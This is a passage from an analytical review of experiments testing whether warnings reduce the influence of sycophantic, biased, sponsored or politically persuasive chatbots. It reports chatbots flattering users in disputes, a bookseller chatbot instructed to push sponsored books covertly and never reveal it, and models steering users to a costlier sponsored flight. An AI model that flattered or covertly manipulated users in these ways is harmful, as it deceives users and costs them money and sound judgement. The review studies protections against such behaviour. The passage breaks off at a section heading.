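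Whether an effect of 0.1 or 0.2 is worth having depends on how much harm the sycophancy did. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't measure that harm because everyone in their experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot. To find what share of the harm a label removes, they would have needed another group that talked to a non-sycophantic model. Cheng and colleagues' live chat study is a rough substitute, since it used the same kind of chatbot, disputes and questions.

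| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot instead of a disapproving one | Shorter label added | Longer label added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | +0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | +0.63 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

*Effect size* d*. The first column is an estimate from the confidence intervals reported by Cheng and colleagues, assuming two groups of equal size.*

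On this comparison, the labels offset between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust that sycophancy produced, but only about 13% of its effect on users' feeling that they were in the right. Even at the favourable end of the confidence intervals, the labels would offset only about 30% of that effect.

The results for willingness to repair are less clear because sycophancy reduced it by only about 0.26. A label could therefore undo more than half of the harm and still fall below 0.15, which the researchers had chosen as the smallest benefit worth detecting. The interval for the shorter label is consistent with it undoing up to about two-thirds of the harm. The longer label did worse, undoing no more than about a third. These shares are approximate because they combine two samples and the first column compares sycophancy with disapproval. The harm would be smaller, and the labels' possible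 share of it larger, if the comparison were with no advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues' main conclusion is that labels change perception without changing influence. The shorter label changed perceived objectivity by −0.11 and feeling in the right by −0.08, each uncertain by about 0.11 either way. Only one of these effects is significant, but they are almost the same size, so the contrast between perception and influence becomes clear only when the labels' effects are compared with sycophancy's.

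A simpler explanation for the small effect on influence is that the labels hardly changed perception either. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, sycophancy had more effect on participants who saw the advisor as objective. This may be partly because people who accept an answer are then likely to call it objective. Even if seeing the chatbot as less objective does protect people, lowering perceived objectivity by a tenth of a standard deviation would not protect them much. A stronger warning might work better, such as one that shows the same chatbot siding with both people in a quarrel.

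Such a demonstration would help a user see that the warning applies to her, which a banner leaves her to work out. A woman who reads that a chatbot "may" agree with her can still suppose that in her case it agreed because she was right. If she has watched it tell two opponents that each of them was right, she has reason to think that its agreement doesn't indicate who was right. She can realise that her sister would have received an equally friendly answer without finding a flaw in her own.

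Ibrahim and colleagues compare their result with a finding about political conversations. They report that Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes when people discuss politics. Overconfidence is a slightly different harm from a changed opinion. Someone can hold the same view about a tax before and after a chat but become surer of it than her reasons justify. She may find this influence especially hard to notice because the chatbot didn't change her opinion.

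### Why warned users stayed convinced

One possible reason is that users don't recognise sycophancy when it is directed at them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only repeated their own view. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, covers three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Those participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

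Ibrahim and colleagues' labels warn that the chatbot may agree "even when you are wrong", so a user who is confident that she was right can easily make the mistake of thinking the warning doesn't apply to her conversation. The warning seems most relevant to people who already doubt themselves, who need it least. The notification that the US attorneys general asked for would avoid this problem by telling a user that a particular answer had been sycophantic.

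Failure to notice may be only part of the explanation. The sycophancy labels made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, yet people remained almost as sure that they were right. Perhaps they became more suspicious of the chatbot in general but didn't apply that suspicion to the answer in front of them. The coin-jar advisees also knew about the bias and corrected for it too little.

Flattery may also work on people who recognise it as insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a marketing study, Chan and Sengupta's *Insincere flattery actually works* (2010), which found that flattery continues to affect such people's behaviour. Chan and Sengupta explain this by "dual attitudes", meaning that a person's first, pleased reaction persists alongside a later, more sceptical judgement. A label would affect only the sceptical judgement. This fits the banner experiment, in which the sycophancy labels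 reduced trust but left people feeling just as understood and cared for.

Two other findings suggest that pleasant feelings are not the main source of a sycophantic chatbot's influence. When Cheng and colleagues gave the same kind of reply in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one, the tone made no detectable difference to whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. This is only partial evidence, because a machine-like reply can still be flattering. A preprint by Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation more directly. PsyPost reports that the chatbots changed attitudes by presenting one-sided facts, while validation explained why people enjoyed talking to them. Flattery may therefore better explain why people return to a sycophantic chatbot than why they believe it.

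One-sided information would be difficult to counter with any label. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that evidence chosen to fit a person's hypothesis makes her more certain without bringing her closer to the truth. Each piece of evidence can be accurate, so checking the answer for errors would not help her. A user asking about a quarrel lacks the other person's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention or consider it. A label may remind her that something could be missing, but she would still have to work out for herself what the other person might have said, and she probably came to the chatbot because she found that hard.

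This explanation fits the evidence best, though no experiment has yet tested it on labels. An experiment could give some users the sycophancy label and others a short account of the dispute from the other person's side. If missing information is the main problem, the second group should become less sure that they were right, even if they trust the chatbot as much as before.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people think the warning is meant for somebody else. Psychologists call it the third-person effect when people accept that a message or a bias influences others but doubt that it influences them. The researchers compare it with preventive health, where people act on a risk only when they feel personally susceptible. The longer label may encourage this reaction because it mentions harm to "people's" relationships. But the shorter label, which uses only "you", did not clearly do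 better. The experiment also did not test whether participants considered themselves exempt, so this explanation is a plausible guess for now.

Their last suggestion is more worrying. A warning might give users a false sense that they understand how the chatbot works, and so make them rely on it more. Similar backfires occurred in some of the experiments with human advisors, but there is little sign of one in these results. Trust fell, and the confidence intervals for both sycophancy labels exclude an increase of more than 0.03 in users' feeling of being in the right. With the longer label, the best estimate is that willingness to repair fell by only 0.01, though it could have fallen by as much as 0.12, nearly half of sycophancy's own effect.

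## Warnings about biased writing suggestions and sponsored products

A warning should be easier to use when the bias has a fixed direction, as it did with the coin jars, than when it follows the user's opinion. Two studies from spring 2026 tested warnings about fixed biases, one with a writing assistant that favoured one side of a public issue and the other with a shopping chatbot that promoted particular books.

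### An assistant that finishes people's sentences

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues. As they typed, an assistant suggested continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A news article, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), describes the design in most detail.

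In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group had no help. A second had an assistant, built on GPT-3.5, whose suggestions favoured testing. A third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote alone. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the questions about testing among unrelated ones.

On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The assistant also had more influence than the list. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of its suggestions. These users weren't a random group, but people who reject every suggestion probably tend to disagree with the suggestions, which would make a shift harder to find.

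The second experiment tested the warnings. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, leaned left or right depending on the topic. For example, someone writing about the death penalty might see suggestions that it should not be legal. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while people who wrote without it did not. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

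Some participants read a warning about the bias before they started writing, and others learned about it immediately after they finished. Neither group shifted detectably less than people who were told nothing. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was very surprised, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

Accounts of the warning differ. Dolan describes it as an explicit warning that the tool was biased, and Scientific American as a warning about possible misinformation. The two warnings would prompt different checks. Someone warned about misinformation looks for false statements and may find none in a suggestion that is accurate but one-sided.

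It is also less certain that the warnings failed than the result suggests. If the researchers divided the 1,097 participants equally among four groups (no assistant, assistant alone, assistant with a warning, assistant with a later explanation), each group had about 275 people. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the researchers can subtract each person's earlier opinion. The experiment could probably have detected a warning that removed most of the assistant's influence, but could easily have missed one that removed a quarter of it.

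### Why writing a view may defeat a warning about its source

To discount advice, a person has to keep it separate from her own opinion. The coin-jar advisee could do this because the figure of 24 dollars was written on someone else's form. A woman who accepts half a sentence about wrongful convictions from the assistant, finishes it herself and builds her next paragraph on it has no separate record of the advice. When she answers the survey question about the death penalty, the argument she remembers is partly her own work, so even if she distrusts the assistant completely, she may not know which part of her opinion to discount.

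Williams-Ceci offered three explanations of how writing could change an attitude, with different implications for warnings. The first is cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their opinion to fit what they have just argued. The second is self-perception, in which people read their essay as a stranger would and infer that they must believe it. A warning ought to help in both cases, because people who can blame the tool for the essay have less reason to treat it as evidence of their own views. The third is biased scanning, in which people who have spent ten minutes arguing for one side find that side's arguments easier to recall. A warning tells them where those arguments came from but doesn't bring the other side's arguments to mind.

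The failed warnings therefore fit biased scanning best, but this is only weak evidence for it because the experiments weren't designed to separate the three explanations. Biased scanning resembles the most plausible explanation for why sycophancy labels failed, which is that a label doesn't supply missing information.

The act of writing may not have contributed to the influence at all. The preprint's abstract attributes part of the influence to people putting biased views into their own text, on the grounds that the assistant influenced them more than the list did. But the assistant's suggestions also appeared repeatedly, while people were deciding what to say next, whereas the list was read once, beforehand. People who accepted no suggestions also shifted, so copying the assistant's words wasn't necessary, although the suggestions may still have steered what those people wrote. A better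 comparison would show the same suggestions at the same moments to people who were reading somebody else's essay as it appeared.

If writing does matter, warnings should fail more often when people use a chatbot to draft something than when they only talk to it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that some warnings reduced a chatbot's influence in conversation. But if a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a letter to her sister, the grievances in it will feel like her own by the time she has edited and signed it, even if she remembers that the chatbot tends to take her side.

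Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning would work if it appeared next to the biased suggestion. The shopping study tested something similar.

### A chatbot that sells books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive their chosen book afterwards. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and labelled them as sponsored, though no publisher had paid for this. Because the selection was random, the sponsored books matched the reader's request as well as the others did, on average.

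One group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each request, the chatbot showed five books, one of them sponsored. The four chat groups differed as follows:

- The neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its catalogue description.
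- The persuading chatbot wrote its own description of each book, under instructions to push the sponsored one strongly and never to reveal that it was doing so.
- The disclosed chatbot had the same instructions to push, but participants read beforehand that it would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside each promoted book.
- The covert chatbot had instructions to push subtly enough that nobody would notice, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

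| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book, before debriefing | Kept the book, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Disclosed chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.8% | 33.8% |
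| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Neither the search page nor the neutral chatbot raised that rate by much, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade greatly increased it with all five models.

### How much the warning and labels removed

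Persuasion raised the share of sponsored choices from 26.8% to 61.2%, an increase of 34.4 percentage points. The warning and labels together lowered the share by 5.7 points, about a sixth of that increase. The shorter sycophancy label seemed to offset a similar share of sycophancy's effect on users' feeling that they were in the right, though both estimates are too uncertain for the similarity to mean much.

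Salvi and colleagues report that the reduction was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.47). They had adjusted this value for ten comparisons, one for each pair of groups, because testing many pairs makes a false positive more likely. The adjustment is sensible, but it also makes a real benefit easier to miss. If the disclosure did reduce sponsored choices by 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would have found a significant result only about one time in seven.

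The unadjusted 95% confidence interval is more useful for a reader who only wants to know how well this disclosure worked. It runs from a reduction of 12.6 points to an increase of 1.1, so the disclosure might have removed more than a third of the chatbot's influence, or none of it. Any backfire was probably small, and the interval rules out anything close to full protection. Even with a 12.6-point reduction, nearly half of the warned participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

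Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers tested the two chatbots in separate studies, the persuading one between 19 and 26 January 2026 and the disclosed one between 9 and 11 February. They recruited both groups in the same way, so the dates can't have caused a difference of 34 points, but they could have affected one as small as 5.7 points. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, the day the second study opened. Some participants in that study may have just read the news, which could have made them warier even without a label.

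### One label, five biased descriptions

Unlike the coin-jar advisors, the chatbots didn't push harder after disclosure. Without disclosure, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer than those of other books, and with disclosure they were 64 words longer. The models also used nearly the same sales techniques in both cases. Differences in the sales pitch explained almost none of the 5.7-point gap. This is only weak evidence that disclosure doesn't lead chatbots to exaggerate strategically, because the models already had instructions to persuade as strongly as they could, which left little room to exaggerate further.

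The models did use one technique more often with disclosure. They sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or especially relevant. Readers of sponsored blogs had drawn a similar conclusion by themselves, but a chatbot, unlike a printed label, can suggest it to users.

The way the models persuaded people may explain why the labels did so little. Salvi and colleagues looked for eleven techniques in the conversations. The models praised the sponsored book extravagantly in nearly every conversation, so this praise couldn't explain why only some people chose it. The two techniques most strongly associated with choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats that made the other four books less appealing and describing those books in a flat phrase or two. Connecting the sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes came third. These are only associations, because the models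 adapted their techniques to each conversation, and readers who were easy to persuade may have drawn out more of them.

If the associations reflect cause and effect, the label was attached to the wrong text. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside a thriller can discount the praise for it. To correct fully, she must also realise that the chatbot has undersold the four books without labels and guess what a fair description of each would have said. This is the same problem of missing information, though here the bias has a clear and constant direction.

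The covert chatbot supports the same conclusion. Its instructions required all book descriptions to be of similar length, which prevented the most obvious neglect of the other books, and it sold far fewer sponsored books than the disclosed one (40.7% against 55.5%). Making the sales pitch less lopsided reduced its influence by 20.5 points, more than three times as much as disclosing it did. But the covert chatbot is a poor model for regulators, because it led many more people to sponsored books than the neutral chatbot did, and few of them noticed.

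### What the participants noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues define detection accuracy as the share of those picks that really were sponsored, counting everyone who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels raised average accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%.

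Nearly all of this increase came from more people reporting bias. Among those who noticed bias, accuracy rose only from 80% without disclosure to 87% with it. But 60% of the people who had read the warning and seen the labels still reported no bias.

The survey questions don't quite support the researchers' conclusion that nearly two in three participants failed to identify the promoted books despite the labels. The questions were about bias, and a participant could have known which books were sponsored without considering the chatbot biased. She might reserve that word for something unfair or hidden, and the labels disclosed the sponsorship. The survey had no question about which books carried a label, so it can't distinguish people who overlooked the labels from people who saw them and thought no worse of the advice. A designer would make the labels bigger to address the first problem,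 but that would do nothing for the second.

Salvi and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that participants took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it with how the chatbot was arguing. Participants' confidence in their choice is consistent with this. On a five-point scale, they rated the chance that the book would suit them at 3.79 without disclosure and 3.78 with it.

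### Whether anyone was worse off

The loss from choosing the worse die was easy to calculate, but it is much harder to say what a reader loses by choosing a sponsored novel, since the sponsored novel was picked at random.

To find out how much participants valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences among the groups. People who had talked to a persuading chatbot kept theirs at least as often as people who had used the search page. The researchers then explained the purpose of the experiment, showed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page.

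The fall was almost the same with disclosure (5.0 points) as without it (5.2). If people had already learned what they needed to know from the warning and labels, the debriefing should have changed fewer minds in the disclosed group. But the debriefing also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which was new information, and some people may have given up their book out of annoyance. In the disclosed group, 23 people gave up their book for the dollar and 3 did the reverse. Roughly 85% of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

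These results are fairly good evidence that the persuasion did little harm in this experiment. Even after the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups kept their books slightly more often than those who had used the search page. But the offer was a rough measure of how much people valued the books. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book, although the catalogue's average price was $7.40. The offer also can't distinguish a book worth $3 to a participant from one worth $6, since the participant would keep either. And none of the participants had read the book they were valuing. They knew it largely from a description written to sell it, and they had never seen a fair description of the alternatives.

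Real sponsorship is also not random, because sellers gain most from paying to promote high-margin products, which are often expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when gently nudged by their instructions, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. A traveller who follows that advice loses the difference in price. A disclosure that removes a sixth of the influence would not prevent most such losses.

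*Just Ask for a Table* also reports a remedy that users can apply themselves: a prompt of about thirty tokens (a token is a word or part of one) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. In the bookshop, a table with the same columns for all five books would have helped, because the chatbot could no longer have neglected four of them. A warning that told people to ask for a table would give them a way to act on their suspicion, but the experiments on readers and writers didn't include such a warning.

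### Advertising labels in ChatGPT

Salvi and colleagues consider labels necessary but far from sufficient, and they suggest that regulators might require companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims. OpenAI describes a similar separation in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, which states that advertisements appear below the answer, are clearly labelled and run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers can't alter the answers. In June 2026, the company changed the label from "Sponsored" to "Ad", according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026). By 21 October, ChatGPT carried advertising in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

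If the separation works as OpenAI describes, these advertisements resemble the neutral chatbot more than the persuading one, because they appear in a particular place on the screen and the model doesn't argue for them. The 61.2% figure therefore shows what could happen if a company let advertisers influence the answers, not what ChatGPT's advertisements do to its users. The 55.5% figure suggests that a label would then offer little protection. Most of the protection comes from the separation, which users can't check by looking at the label.

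Little is known about how much the labels themselves matter. *LLMAdBench* (2026) notes that researchers have done comparatively little systematic work on the effects of disclosure. Its tests vary where an advertisement appears in a chatbot's answer and whether it carries a "Sponsored" tag.

A newer format comes closer to the persuading chatbot. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A business sponsors each agent, and people can start a conversation with it after clicking an advertisement. A Korean journalist, 최 (2026), reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that the test involves some American advertisers, and that OpenAI clearly marks these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

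Such an agent resembles the disclosed bookseller, but its label may work better. A Sponsored Agent's label covers the entire conversation, including anything the agent says about competing products, whereas the bookseller was presented as a guide to the whole catalogue and its label applied to one book in five. The user has also chosen to talk to a seller, so she may expect a sales pitch. But people who click on an advertisement are already interested in the product and may be easier to persuade than someone browsing for a novel.

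The user can also ask ChatGPT for a second opinion on an advertisement. ChatGPT can't see the advertisements by default, but she can share one with it, and OpenAI states that advertisers don't influence its answers. That would supply the missing comparison, but only if she thinks to ask, and the surgeon's disclosure didn't make patients more interested in a second opinion.

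## Warnings that halved a chatbot's political persuasion

The labels in the bookshop experiment removed perhaps a sixth of the chatbot's influence. Two papers from August and September 2026 report warnings that removed about half. In both, the chatbot was trying to change people's political opinions, and people were warned that it was or might be doing so.

### One chatbot and three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the AI Act took effect. They recruited 1,500 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each one a policy from a list of 60. Participants rated the policy on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted about it for two to six rounds, and rated it again. They knew the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade them with facts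 and evidence without revealing that goal.

The policies came from a pool of 688 that Hackenburg and colleagues had used in an earlier British experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr favoured those on which chatbots had persuaded people most, so their results apply to issues where people are fairly easy to persuade.

One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card that carried the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and said they were talking to a chatbot. The third saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which warned that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and quoted its instructions. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a short version remained above and below the chat. The chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments.

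| | No disclosure | Identity label | Identity label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in support (points) | +12.6 | +13.1 | +6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

After adjusting for participants' first ratings, the researchers estimate that the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no disclosure. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 9.2 points, or about a third to nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's effect. This reduction (*d* = 0.25) is small by the usual convention, but the chatbot's own effect was only about twice as large.

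The reduction was similar for the more persuadable half of the policies (7.6 points) and the less persuadable half (6.2 points). Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also estimated a reduction for all 60 policies. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because only about eight people per group discussed each policy, and the statistical model pulls such uncertain estimates towards the overall average.

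### Why the identity label made no difference

The identity label had almost no effect. The group that saw it moved half a point more than the group without a disclosure, but had also started out slightly less favourable to the policies. Adjusting for that difference shrinks the gap to 0.06 points.

In the equivalence test, a change of less than 3.7 points in either direction counted as negligible. The 90% confidence interval, which is standard for such a test, ran from −1.97 to +2.08 points, within those bounds. The bounds are rather generous, since a label could remove more than a quarter of a 12.6-point effect and still count as negligible. But the interval is much narrower than the bounds and leaves room for a reduction of only about a sixth.

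Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they hadn't overlooked it. The likelier explanation is that they learned nothing new from it. Nearly everyone knew they had talked to an AI, whichever card they had seen, and 29.5% of participants without a label falsely remembered seeing one.

An older experiment suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a short AI-written message supporting one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. Only 31% of the last group thought the author was an AI, so most people who saw the AI label would not otherwise have assumed that. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average,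 and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label (interval −1.7 to +2.0). Readers evidently don't infer that an argument is one-sided from knowing that an AI wrote it. However, calling the model an expert may have made the message more credible and offset some of their distrust.

Experiments on live conversations disagree about whether a persuader's identity matters when people are mistaken about what they are talking to. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. It was about equally persuasive whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". But only 45% of those told it was an expert clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected it was an AI.

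Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, did find a difference when people discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who believed their partner was human. The researchers excluded 87 people from the second group, roughly a third of it, because they doubted that their partner was human. The rest may have been more trusting in general, which could explain some of the difference. If the result holds, an identity label can reduce a chatbot's influence on people who would otherwise mistake it for a person, but hardly anyone in the British experiment would have made that mistake.

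### A general warning about persuasive AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that is much easier to write. Participants read that language models sometimes make honest mistakes, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models "may present information in a biased or selective way". The warning doesn't include whether the chatbot they are about to use has such instructions.

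In the first of the two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome was the average of four ratings and one choice of which organisation should receive a donation. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's position by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.7 to 2.9).

In the second experiment, 1,216 participants each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. Some saw the general warning. Others saw the same warning plus a sentence saying that in this case the AI "was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or disagree) with a particular statement.

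The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.23 points and the specific one by 3.50, a difference that is far from significant (0.27 points, *p* = 0.86). The specific warning therefore had no detectable advantage, even though it named the direction of the persuasion and confirmed that this particular chatbot had been given such a goal. But a real advantage could easily have gone undetected, because the interval around the difference, judging from the reported test, extends about 3 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of either warning.

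Stating the direction of the bias might add little, plausibly because a chatbot arguing for the death penalty reveals its side within a message or two. A participant who has read that chatbots can be one-sided can then work out the direction from the conversation. The jar advisee couldn't do this, since a suggestion of 24 dollars doesn't reveal whether it is too high or too low.

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This figure is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. They expressed each result as a percentage of the shift among unwarned participants on the same topic, then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The groups compared in the second experiment had about 27 people each, so the unwarned participants will sometimes have shifted unusually far by chance.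 When that happens, the warning looks more effective and the percentage looks more precise, so it gets more weight in the average.

Orchinik and Rand also report the results in points. Unwarned participants shifted by 8.42 points on average, and the warnings reduced the shift by 2.06 points, which implies a reduction of about a quarter. This fraction is rough too, because the interval around 8.42 runs from 0.5 to 16.3. There is good evidence that the warnings helped (*p* = 0.002 for the reduction in points), but the reduction could well be closer to a quarter than a half.

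The warnings didn't significantly lower trust in generative AI as a whole. The estimated change was −0.8 points on a 100-point scale, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 2.4 points.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Both papers draw on a theory from consumer research. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. For example, a shopper who recognises a sales pitch can allow for it. On this theory, a disclosure should help when it leads people to recognise an attempt they would otherwise have missed, and do little when the attempt is obvious or the disclosure doesn't mention one.

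The British results fit this well. Participants who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them than those who saw the identity label (by 0.71 on a seven-point scale). They also reported arguing against it more in their heads (by 0.49) and found it more manipulative (by 0.62). They were hardly any angrier, which suggests they resisted by thinking about the arguments rather than out of anger. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked these questions after the final attitude ratings, so the answers can't show that the extra thinking caused the resistance.

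Psychologists had been testing warnings of this kind since the 1960s. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of experiments in which people learned that someone was about to argue against their opinion. Negative numbers in the table mean that warned people agreed with the message less than people who received it without a warning.

| Warning or situation | Effect on agreement (*d*) | Studies |
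|---|---|---|
| All warnings | −0.38 | 17 |
| Warning gives only the intent to persuade | −0.45 | 5 |
| Warning gives only the topic and position | −0.42 | 7 |
| Warning gives the intent, topic and position | −0.39 | 3 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for the listener | −0.92 | 6 |
| Topic with little consequence for the listener | −0.01 | 6 |
| An unrelated task distracts people after the warning | +0.20 (not significant) | 3 |

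The content of the warning made little difference, just as naming the direction of the bias made little difference in the second American experiment. Having a reason and a chance to think mattered more. Students resisted much more after a warning if the message proposed a new exam requirement that would start immediately instead of years later. The average of −0.92 probably exaggerates this, because two small experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 10 and 20 students per group, found effects beyond −2. Warnings had no detectable effect when people had to do an unrelated task between the warning and the message.

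Warnings didn't fully protect people from persuasion. In seven studies, people who received both a warning and a message still ended up slightly closer to the message's position than people who received neither (*d* = 0.21). Similarly, participants who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points toward the position it argued for.

### Did warned people resist, or only say so?

People who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. They could report a smaller change to look independent, even if the chatbot persuaded them as much as anyone else.

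Wood and Quinn give some reason to take this seriously. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, warned people moved towards the position they were about to hear (*d* = 0.37). The shift was larger when they expected an expert or a very persuasive message, and it largely disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people agreed in advance so that they wouldn't feel gullible when the message persuaded them. If a warning can lead people to change their reported opinions to protect their self-image before a message, it might do so afterwards too.

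Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that participants who saw the intent disclosure were about twice as likely to write something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" during the chat, before anyone asked for their final rating. They also sent slightly more messages than participants without a disclosure, so they weren't simply ending the conversation early. But people who want to seem independent might object during the chat as well as in their final rating, and most participants used none of the phrases the researchers searched for.

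In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, participants also chose whether $100 should go to a group that fights gentrification or to one that promotes zoning reform. This choice comes closer to a real test than a rating does, because it is harder to dismiss as politeness or pride. However, the published result averages the choice with four ordinary ratings, so it doesn't show whether the warning changed the donations.

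Neither team asked participants for their opinions again weeks later. A follow-up would have been informative because people who had only hidden a change of mind have less reason to keep hiding it once they forget the warning and the chat.

### Arguing against people's own views

In the American experiments, the chatbot usually argued against the participant's side. It argued for more support if her first rating was below 40, for less if her rating was above 60, and in a random direction if it was in between.

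People who give an extreme rating once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Some of the average shift of 8.42 points was therefore probably not persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it. This means the warnings may have reduced persuasion by more than the percentages suggest. The comparison between warned and unwarned participants is still fair, since both groups' ratings would have drifted in the same way.

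The design also limits how far the result applies to other chatbots. A participant who has her own view to defend can find counterarguments more easily. If the chatbot agrees with her, she has to find fault with arguments she likes, which may be why sycophancy labels had less effect.

The British experiment provides limited evidence on this because it assigned policies without regard to participants' views. Initial support averaged about 50 out of 100, and the chatbot was instructed to strengthen the support of anyone who already agreed. People who fully supported a policy reported arguing with the chatbot about one point less, on a seven-point scale, than people who were neutral. The intent disclosure didn't detectably change this difference. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this only for counterarguing and anger, not for attitude change, so it is unclear whether the disclosure protected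 supporters as well as it protected opponents.

### One warning, shown once, by an honest campaign

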